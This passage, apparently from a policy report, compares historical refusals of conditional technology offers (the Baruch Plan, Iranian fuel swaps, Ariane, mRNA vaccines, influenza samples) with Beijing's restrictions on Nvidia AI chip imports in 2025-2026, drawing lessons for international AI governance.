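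If China had accepted the bid, it might have paid Siemens's full price in 2004, or Siemens might have lowered the price during ordinary contract talks. The success of Siemens's rivals might have led it to charge less for faster trains in any case. The record for India is fuller because IBM put its last offer in writing. It shows what India turned down, but not whether IBM would have kept its promises on exports or whether Hindustan Computers would have grown as fast with IBM still in the market.

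ICL and IBM faced the same Indian law at the same time, and only IBM left, so at least one foreign company could meet the demand. The comparison is of limited use, though, because ICL had already accepted Indian part-ownership of its manufacturing unit in the 1960s, which made the final concession smaller for it than for IBM.

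## Nuclear, satellite and health offers with conditions attached: case histories

IBM and Siemens wanted money and control over their own businesses. Governments that offer nuclear technology usually also want to know how the other country uses it, so they ask for inspections or a promise not to build certain plants. Proposed AI agreements would attach similar conditions to chips and computing power. The nuclear record goes back to 1946 and includes some refusals that won better terms and others that ended the talks.

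### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and other bomb materials and run every plant with a military use. Countries could still build power stations and do research. The United States would transfer its bombs, materials and plants to the authority in stages.

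Baruch also wanted any country that broke the rules to face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to the order of the steps, since Baruch's plan would have required it to accept controls while the United States still had bombs. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons at once and discuss enforcement afterwards. The United States would then have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

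Neither government changed its position over the next six months. In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union made more specific proposals in June 1947, but the talks ended without an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet refusal was probably not an attempt to get a better offer. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that the talks failed for several separate reasons, and that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. It cautions that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The United States also never tested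 Soviet interest by improving its offer.

Baruch had adapted his plan from a report by a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group wanted to spread the authority's reactors and other plants among several countries, so that no side would have all of them if the authority collapsed.

### Atoms for Peace and the dispute over inspections

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The United States then supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries. In return, the recipients promised peaceful use and accepted safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, later took over most of the checking.

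India wanted nuclear technology but objected to the inspections. Homi Bhabha, who led its nuclear programme, argued at the 1956 conference on the IAEA's statute that safeguards would burden the countries that needed help, while countries with their own weapons and materials would escape them. He particularly disliked a proposal to let the agency control the plutonium that a recipient's reactors produced. The final statute let recipients keep the plutonium they needed for peaceful reactors and research, and allowed the agency to demand only the surplus.

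India also found a supplier that asked for less. In 1956 Canada agreed to provide a research reactor in return for a promise to use it peacefully, and did not require inspections. India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion in 1974. For its first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, India accepted safeguards to get American reactors that needed enriched fuel. In 1978 Congress restricted nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear plants to inspectors, and American fuel shipments to Tarapur soon stopped. France took over the fuel supply in 1982. Most of India's other reactors run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment.

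In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to nuclear trade with India even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have given up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India opened 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and kept its weapons. These terms were much better than it could have had in 1978, but India had waited 30 years for them, and US interest in India as a counterweight to China probably mattered more than India's persistence.

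### Fuel for Iran in place of enrichment

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Fuel for power stations is usually 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and bomb material is about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so several governments offered to guarantee Iran a supply of reactor fuel if it stopped enriching uranium itself.

In August 2005 Britain, France and Germany offered Iran an assured supply of nuclear fuel and a reserve stock in a third country if it promised not to make its own fuel, with a review of that promise after ten years. Iran rejected the offer within days because it did not recognise a right to enrich. Russia then proposed that Iran become part-owner of an enrichment plant on Russian territory, which Iran turned down in March 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear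 Issue, 2003-2013*. In June 2006 a larger group that included the United States and China offered modern reactors and a five-year stock of fuel. Iran objected to the condition that it suspend enrichment first.

Iran had reason to doubt that part-ownership would protect it from a supply cut-off. In the 1970s it had invested in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, but it received no enriched uranium after the 1979 revolution. But Iran had also hidden nuclear work from inspectors until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. A government that wanted to be able to build a bomb would have refused these offers just as firmly as one that feared a cut-off.

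### How delay changed the value of the fuel swap

In June 2009 Iran asked the IAEA for help in refuelling a small reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The reactor needs uranium enriched to about 20 percent, which Iran did not yet produce. The United States proposed a swap in which Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Russia in one batch before the end of the year. Russia would enrich it further, and France would make it into 120 kilograms of fuel, which would reach Iran about a year later. Iran agreed in principle on 1 October.

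The offering states mainly wanted the 1,200 kilograms of uranium out of Iran because, if enriched further, it could have provided enough material for about one bomb. Removing it would have left Iran with only as much as it had in August 2008, according to *Containing the Iranian Nuclear Crisis*.

Iran then objected that it would have to give up its uranium a year before it got the fuel. It demanded "100 percent guarantees" and suggested either a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil or an exchange in small batches (Crail, *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran*, 2010). The other governments offered to pay for transport, to guarantee the fuel in a political statement, and to let the IAEA hold the uranium in a third country until the fuel arrived. Iran still gave no clear answer. Many Iranian politicians opposed the swap, at least partly because they opposed President Ahmadinejad.

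On 17 May 2010 Iran accepted similar terms in the Tehran Declaration, an agreement with Brazil and Turkey. Iran would deposit 1,200 kilograms of uranium in Turkey within a month, and Turkey would return it if the fuel did not come within a year. Iran confirmed its agreement in a letter a week later (Amano, 2010, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano (Excerpts)*). But by then the same 1,200 kilograms was a much smaller share of what Iran had produced.

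| Date | Low-enriched uranium produced so far (kg) | Share that 1,200 kg would remove | Amount left (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2009 | 1,763 | 68% | 563 |
| 1 May 2010 | 2,427 | 49% | 1,227 |
| 6 August 2010 | 2,803 | 43% | 1,603 |
| 17 October 2010 | 3,135 | 38% | 1,935 |

The October total comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), and the IAEA verified it. The August total, from the IAEA's report of the same name (2010), is an Iranian estimate. All the weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and the amounts actually in stock were somewhat smaller. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fuel Swaps Compared* (2010) used a stock of 1,500 kilograms for 2009, which is why it found that the first swap would have removed nearly 80 percent of Iran's stock and the second only about 50 percent.

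Iran had also begun enriching some of its uranium to 20 percent in February 2010, which brought it closer to bomb material. Its nuclear chief first said this would stop if other countries supplied the fuel, but on the day of the Tehran Declaration he said it would continue. France, Russia and the United States rejected the declaration in June, mainly because it did not deal with the 20 percent enrichment or the larger stockpile. Brazil felt misled because President Obama had written to its president in April supporting a plan to remove 1,200 kilograms of uranium from Iran and hold it in Turkey. Brazil's foreign minister said nobody had told him the 20 percent enrichment would rule out a deal, but American officials disputed this.

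Iran's acceptance does not show that it had been holding out for the arrangement with Turkey. Iran accepted after the other side had improved its offer, as a bargaining government would, but the Security Council was about to impose new sanctions, and Washington thought Iran had agreed only to avoid them.

Even a prompt swap would have had only a temporary effect, because the deal did not require Iran to stop enriching uranium, as Barzashka and Oelrich point out in *Iran Fuel Negotiations* (2010). Iran produced about 3.9 kilograms a day between late November 2009 and May 2010. At that rate, if the swap had left it with 563 kilograms, it would have had 1,200 again in less than six months.

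By October 2010, American officials reportedly wanted Iran to send 2,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad. Barzashka and Oelrich calculated that Iran would still have had about 1,100 kilograms, enough for a bomb if enriched further. Fuel in exchange for all the uranium it gave up, including its 20 percent enriched uranium, would have run the Tehran Research Reactor until 2050, when the reactor would be 83 years old.

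Enrichment was Iran's inside option. An inside option usually helps a party get better terms, but enrichment also made the proposed deal less valuable to the other side, which responded by asking for more.

Iran did eventually get better terms. The 2015 nuclear agreement let it enrich uranium to 3.67 percent and keep 300 kilograms, whereas the 2005 European offer had allowed no enrichment. In return, Iran accepted extensive inspections and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. By then it had endured years of sanctions, and the United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. In November 2026, Washington was seeking written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and stop enriching (*US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, Hindustan Times, 2026). Ten days earlier, a senior Iranian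 official had repeated that the uranium would not go abroad (*Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, RFE/RL).

### Why developing states objected to fuel banks

A fuel bank is a reserve of enriched uranium for countries whose usual supplier cuts them off for political reasons. Its supporters hoped it would make countries less interested in building their own enrichment plants. Many developing states saw it as a first step towards banning them from building any. The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but these states feared that rich countries would start to treat enrichment as a privilege of those that already had it. They also worried that the bank's managers would be open to the same political pressure as the original supplier.

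These states used their seats on the IAEA's board to hold up plans for a fuel bank in June 2009, and several voted against a Russian fuel reserve that the board approved that November. The board approved the IAEA's own bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The bank's rules do not require customers to give up enrichment. It is in Kazakhstan and received its first uranium in 2019.

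The bank addresses the objection about rights better than the fear of a cut-off. It sells only to countries that have no unresolved problems with IAEA inspectors, so it would have been no use to Iran. It also holds enriched uranium rather than finished fuel. In 2010 only Argentina and France could make fuel for the Tehran reactor, so a guaranteed supply of uranium would still have left Iran dependent on one of them.

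### American launches and the Ariane rocket

In the early 1970s France and Germany built two experimental communications satellites, called Symphonie, but had no rocket to launch them because Europe's rocket, Europa, had failed repeatedly. The United States agreed to launch the satellites on condition that France and Germany did not use them commercially. It wanted to protect Intelsat, the international satellite network in which an American company was the largest shareholder.

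France and Germany accepted the condition, and American rockets launched the satellites in 1974 and 1975. But in July 1973, European governments had agreed to develop a new rocket, Ariane, with France paying more than 60 percent of the cost. Ariane first flew in December 1979 and later carried about half of the world's commercial satellites. By imposing the condition, the United States protected Intelsat for a few years but also helped create a competitor to its own rockets.

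French officials had wanted a European rocket long before Symphonie, though they often cited the satellite as proof that Europe needed one. European governments had been working on the Europa rocket since the early 1960s. The American condition probably did more to persuade France's partners, some of which would have been content to buy launches. Ariane also owed part of its success to an American decision to rely on the space shuttle, which stopped carrying commercial satellites after the Challenger disaster of 1986.

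### China and foreign mRNA vaccines

China never approved a foreign mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 for general use on the mainland, although these vaccines prevented illness better than the older type that China produced. In 2020, the Chinese company Fosun arranged to sell a vaccine from the German company BioNTech in China, but regulators did not approve it. Moderna, an American company, also wanted to sell its vaccine there. According to press reports in October 2022, the talks failed because China wanted Moderna to hand over its technology and the company refused.

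China lifted most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, and infections rose quickly. The United States said it was ready to provide vaccines, and in January 2023 the European Union offered them free. Chinese officials replied that their own supply was adequate. Neither offer required China to accept inspections or limits on use, so the only known condition in dispute was the one China had set for Moderna.

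China was selective about what it refused. It let Germany send BioNTech's vaccine for German citizens living in China, and residents of Hong Kong could already get it. It also imported Paxlovid, Pfizer's Covid drug, but talks on adding it to the state insurance list failed in January 2023 because officials thought the price was too high. China was therefore willing to use foreign medicine and to negotiate over its price. Its refusal to approve the vaccines fits better with protecting Chinese vaccine makers, or the country's reputation for self-sufficiency, than with holding out for a discount.

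China approved its first domestic mRNA vaccine, made by CSPC, in March 2023, after the winter wave had ended. Officials reported nearly 60,000 Covid-related deaths in hospitals over five weeks, and outside researchers estimated that the true number was many times higher. It is uncertain how many of these people a foreign vaccine would have saved. Data from Hong Kong suggested that three doses of a Chinese vaccine protected older people from severe illness almost as well as three doses of BioNTech's, but many older people on the mainland had not had three doses of any vaccine.

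### Indonesia's influenza samples

Indonesia withheld something other countries wanted, rather than refusing something they offered. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), whose partner laboratories passed suitable viruses to vaccine makers. Indonesia had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country at the time. When it learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, it stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesia gave its viruses away and would not be able to afford the vaccines made from them.

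Withholding the samples put everyone at risk, including Indonesians, because scientists could not easily tell whether the virus was becoming more dangerous. Critics also disputed Indonesia's claim to own a virus. But vaccine makers and foreign governments had no substitute for the samples, and WHO members began negotiating new rules in 2007.

WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries are expected to share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts with WHO and choose from a list of commitments. They can, for example, donate at least 10 percent of the vaccine they make during a pandemic, or reserve at least 10 percent for WHO to buy at an affordable price. Companies that use WHO's influenza laboratory network also together pay half of its running costs.

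Indonesia won these terms with the support of other developing countries, and its argument grew stronger when rich countries bought most of the early vaccine during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The framework does not cover seasonal influenza or other diseases, and nobody has yet had to enforce its contracts in an influenza pandemic.

### Better terms, failed talks and rival systems

Most of the refusals that improved the terms came from governments that could withhold something besides their business as customers. Indonesia had virus samples, Iran had uranium, and the developing states on the IAEA's board had votes. France and Germany could withhold only the business of launching two satellites, and the United States kept its condition.

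Talks ended when one side rejected the main purpose of the offer. The Soviet Union did not want outside control of its nuclear programme, and Iran in 2005 did not want to give up enrichment, so more generous supplies would probably not have persuaded either. Moderna's talks with China failed in much the same way, except that the seller rejected the condition.

Ariane, China's mRNA vaccine and Iran's centrifuges all gave their owners an alternative to a foreign supplier. A government can also use such an alternative to reopen negotiations. Iran's refusals in 2005 and 2006 ended the talks, but the enrichment programme it built afterwards was the main thing it had to trade in 2015.

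The influenza framework took four years, Ariane took more than six to reach its first flight, and Iran waited ten for an agreement that let it enrich uranium. A government that held out that long over AI chips would miss several generations of them.

### Lessons for AI and the limits of the nuclear comparison

Nuclear agreements suggest that sharing benefits can persuade states to accept inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five sets of security agreements and found that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons both attract members by helping them with peaceful uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) applies the idea to AI, proposing that only countries that accept an international AI agency's safeguards be allowed to import the most advanced chips.

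Such an arrangement could provoke the same complaint as the fuel banks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the criticism that a club of technologically advanced states would deepen the divide between them and everyone else. It also summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the relative success of the NPT with the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They doubt that the major powers will reach an agreement on AI similar to the NPT until those powers share an understanding of what would make it stable.

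The Iranian swap offers two more practical lessons. When neither side wants to go first, a third country can hold the goods until both have delivered. An agreement on a fixed quantity can also lose its value during the negotiations. If a government offered to put 100,000 chips under inspection, those chips might be most of its computing power when talks began and a small part of it two years later. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing on a share of the total, although they would then have to know the total.

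The comparison with nuclear technology is weaker in other respects. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes, whereas AI also depends on software that people can copy. Belfield argues, however, that advanced chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use nuclear goods that supplier countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. His argument assumes that the best AI will keep needing enormous computing power in a few large data centres. It would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need or if developers could spread training over many small sites.

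Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and they can infer a lot about its intentions from whether the figure is 4 percent or 90 percent. Examining a chip doesn't reveal its purpose, because the same chip can train a model for a hospital or for an army. Inspectors would have to learn what it was computing, which companies and governments both want to keep secret.

Refusing AI is likely to hurt a country more, and sooner, than refusing nuclear technology did in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments then controlled nearly all nuclear technology, and its economic value was unclear. AI is already in use throughout the economy, and private companies do most of the development. A government that turns down chips can therefore expect complaints from its own companies within months, which Soviet leaders did not have to worry about in 1946.

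Zaidi and Dafoe also observe that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country has enough to strike back after an attack. Such a country can accept a limit without much risk. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a government may be reluctant to accept any fixed limit on its computing power, however generous the offer that comes with it.

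## China and American AI chips, 2025 to 2026

Between July 2025 and November 2026, Beijing limited purchases of Nvidia chips through a regulator's summons, private advice to companies, customs checks, rules on public money and individual import permits. It announced very little of this, so most of what outsiders know about the Chinese side comes from unnamed sources. The American side is better documented, through rules, testimony to Congress and statements by Nvidia, but Washington changed its policy several times. Nvidia itself stopped shipments in November 2026.

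### The H20 ban and its reversal

The H20, which Nvidia introduced in late 2023, calculates too slowly to be much use for training large models, but its memory suits inference. On 9 April 2025 the US Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of the H20 to China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that Washington raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent the same day, and that by July it had not published a rule to back up the letter. Nvidia put the cost of the restriction at $5.5 billion.

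On 14 July Nvidia announced that it would reapply for licences, because the White House had assured it they would be granted. American officials disagreed about what Washington had received in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that allowing H20 sales was a concession for access to Chinese rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. Beijing also publicly denied that there was an exchange. In August Washington agreed to license the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

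Chinese companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia ordered another 300,000 from its manufacturer, according to a Reuters report described in *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again* (Lim, 2025).

Beijing first responded publicly, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged backdoors. The next day the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" that asked the company to prove its chips were secure. The regulator can use cybersecurity and data rules to keep foreign technology out of important computer systems, but the summons was a milder step that did not ban purchases of the H20. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, still expected companies to hold off on buying the chip for a while because they could not tell what the regulator would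 do next.

Over the following weeks, officials sent companies private notices that questioned their reliance on American chips and promoted Chinese ones. Digital Watch's *China pushes back on Nvidia chip sales, undercutting Trump’s proposed export deal* reports that the notices discouraged using the H20, especially for government and security work, but did not ban it. Companies tend to follow such informal instructions, known as window guidance, because they need the same officials' goodwill for other business.

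The guidance seems to have worked. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for August to October 2025, far less than an order for 300,000 chips would suggest. Washington may also have held down sales by being slow to write rules for collecting its 15 percent.

### Customs checks and public money

In September 2025 the pressure spread to the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. The same month, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law in connection with an earlier takeover. The finding gave Beijing another case to pursue against the company, though it did not restrict any chip.

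In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers had begun stricter checks at major ports, looking first for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D and later for smuggled chips as well. These checks are harder to ignore than a ministry's advice because a company cannot use chips that customs is holding. They also reach small importers that officials would not think to call.

A month later Reuters reported that new data centres receiving state money had to use Chinese AI chips. The order was a procurement rule for publicly funded projects and did not cover private companies building with their own money, so *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* overstates its scope by describing it as a ban on American chips. Reuters' unnamed sources said that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them.

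A procurement rule is harder to undo than a phone call, because a data centre built around Huawei's chips will not switch back when the rule is relaxed. Beijing also offered energy subsidies of up to 50 percent to companies that bought Chinese chips. The subsidies helped offset the inefficiency of Huawei's largest system, which used five times as many chips as comparable Nvidia systems and considerably more electricity.

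Chinese officials also had an older rule they could begin enforcing whenever they wanted. In 2024 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, issued energy-efficiency standards that technically barred the H20 from new installations. Rhodium Group points out that such a rule signals Beijing's long-term intentions even if nobody enforces it.

### Washington approves the H200 and Beijing blocks it

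On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much better offer than the H20. The H200 could train large models, and it had belonged to the most powerful line of AI chips on the market until Nvidia launched its Blackwell generation in late 2024. Blackwell chips remained off limits to Chinese customers.

The formal rule took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, the Commerce Department had presumed it would reject applications to sell such chips to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the department would now judge each application separately if the exporter certified, among other things, that American customers had enough supply.

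The rule also imposed obligations on Chinese buyers. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a Chinese cloud company that rented out H200s would have to screen its customers and keep out anyone on U.S. restricted lists, even if they only used the chips remotely. The United States collected its 25 percent share as a tariff when Nvidia brought the chips in from Taiwan, where TSMC made them, before they went on to China.

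The week the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told the agents who clear shipments that the H200 could not enter. Officials had also called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless they had to. Reuters cited unnamed sources, and Beijing published no ban. Within weeks Beijing had authorised the 400,000 chips for three companies, as Wang and Delach describe, so the block was not a settled decision.

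American approvals continued through the spring. Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the commerce official who later testified to Congress, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. For the ten companies, the American licence was no longer the main obstacle. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in May that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and that she did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

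Meanwhile, the United States was closing a loophole in its chip export licensing. On 31 May the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023. Some exporters may have assumed it had lapsed, because in May 2025 the department said it would not enforce later, broader AI chip rules.

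### Import permits, one company at a time

On 8 July 2026 the news site The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to buy some H200s. Officials had not settled the total, but it might be below 200,000. That is a modest number for a whole country, since a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to The Straits Times. The Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called China's position on American chip exports consistent, favoured cooperation that benefits both countries, and opposed using technology and trade as political weapons.

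Case-by-case approval gives officials more control than a ban or a fixed quota. They can favour one company over another, ask for a better justification, or stop imports by leaving applications unanswered. Applicants also have to tell the government how much more computing power they need, which might help officials plan domestic production.

AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that deliveries were still minimal when Kessler testified to Congress on 14 July. ByteDance and Tencent received chips under the new permits in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the chips Washington had licensed had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

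*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast even after the August deliveries. The forecast was too cautious for the quarter ending 25 October, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200.

### Training chips and weaker cards

Beijing reportedly preferred that companies use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. This would have been easiest to enforce when companies applied for the chips and had to give their reasons. Enforcing it afterwards would be much harder, because a company can use an H200 imported for training to run the finished model, and officials would have to inspect its workloads to find out.

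The same companies were also ordering a weaker Nvidia product that complied with American export limits. In October 2026, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported that the three had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. 杨's Chinese summary of the report, *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* (2026), gives a list price of about $11,400 per card and puts orders from all Chinese customers at more than 6 million.

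Nvidia could not come close to meeting this demand. It told customers it would make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. It told partners they might get only 5 to 10 percent of their orders, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards if that share applied to all the Chinese orders. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers expected only tens of thousands by early 2027. The shortage came from limited production and did not require either government to refuse anything.

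The companies probably ordered more than they needed, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to ask for ten times as much. The orders also reflect what the companies wanted, which may differ from what Beijing would have let in. A year earlier, regulators had reportedly told some of the same companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D. If the companies meant to use the new cards for inference, they were also going against Beijing's preference for using Chinese chips there.

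### November 2026: new American rules and Nvidia's withdrawal

Chinese companies that could not import enough chips could rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where American chips were easier to get, so Beijing's import limits hurt them less. In mid-November Washington moved to restrict such rentals.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about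 760 H200s.

The rule adds together data centres that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites. The rule also applies to data centres that start serving Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Washington also imposed licence requirements on chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considered chips likely to be diverted, with an exception for qualifying American companies there.

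Sources differ slightly on the rule's dates. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, dated its announcement 15 November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) says the rule came out and took effect on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, says officials filed it on the 16th and it took effect when it was published on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

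The American government was divided over the policy. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Shortly before the announcement, Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing.

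Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in the second week of November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. On 17 November Kress, now interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

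Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) treats the halt as a retreat under American pressure, and notes that Nvidia set up a board committee on export controls and national security the same day. That explanation is plausible, but Beijing was also keeping most of the chips out, and Nvidia had little reason to send more to Hong Kong while hundreds of thousands were already waiting there. Without an explanation from Nvidia, outsiders cannot tell how much each government contributed to the halt.

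The rule on renting may matter more to Nvidia than the lost H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Four quarters of H200 sales at the autumn rate would have brought in less than $10 billion. Kress said unfilled orders for newer chips would keep total revenue from falling.

By early December Nvidia had not announced that it would resume shipments. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami that month and that their trade truce ran until 10 January 2027.

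### Which figures agree

The published numbers for the H200 range from 10,000 to 600,000, partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Early 2026 | Purchases Beijing authorised for three companies | Wang and Delach |
| Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 | Possible total of Beijing's approvals | Two unnamed people, in The Straits Times |
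| "Very few" | 14 July 2026 | Licensed shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong | Kessler, on the record, in Quaggin |
| Up to 100,000 per company | August 2026 | Each buyer's American licence | James, without a named source |
| About 10,000 each | November 2026 | Chips that several internet companies had obtained | One unnamed person, in AsiaOne |
| About 600,000 | November 2026 | Chips stored in Hong Kong | Two unnamed people, in AsiaOne |

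The American and Chinese limits apply at different borders. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an H200 needs an American licence to reach either place. But Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, and Beijing's import permits apply only when a chip crosses from there to the mainland. Ten companies, each licensed to buy up to 100,000 chips, could have bought a million in total. A stock of 600,000 is therefore within the American limit, though it is more than three times what Beijing was reportedly willing to admit.

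Beijing's two totals are harder to compare. The 400,000 chips were for three companies, while the July figure was for a wider group and officials were still working it out. The July figure probably replaced the earlier one, but no Chinese document confirms either figure.

The reported deliveries to the mainland fit the July figure. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips each, the total would be 100,000, but the reports mention only "several" companies, which implies a lower total. Some chips also arrived through intermediaries, in small quantities that nobody has counted. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a university procurement notice from 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, so the large internet companies were not the only buyers.

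The size of the Hong Kong stockpile most needs confirmation. Kessler's count included Hong Kong, so if he was right, nearly all 600,000 chips must have arrived between mid-July and early November. Nvidia's accounts do not show sales on that scale. The $2.4 billion of Hopper revenue would come to $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, about a third of the list price of the much weaker RTX Pro 5500. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, the same revenue would pay for 96,000 chips, close to the number the internet companies are said to have received.

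Both reports could still be accurate. A company normally records a sale only when the customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the chips in Hong Kong. In that case Nvidia would have borne much of the cost of Beijing's delay, on top of what Chinese developers lost by going without the chips. Alternatively, the two unnamed people may have overestimated the stock.

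## What the chip record shows about motives and results

Washington had licensed the chips waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, and Chinese companies wanted to use them. Observers have given several reasons why Beijing kept most of them out, only some of which would have left Washington anything to bargain over. Beijing may have been holding out for better chips or a better trade deal, protecting Chinese chipmakers, guarding against a supply cut-off, or responding to an insult. Its agencies may also have disagreed with one another.

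### The rival explanations

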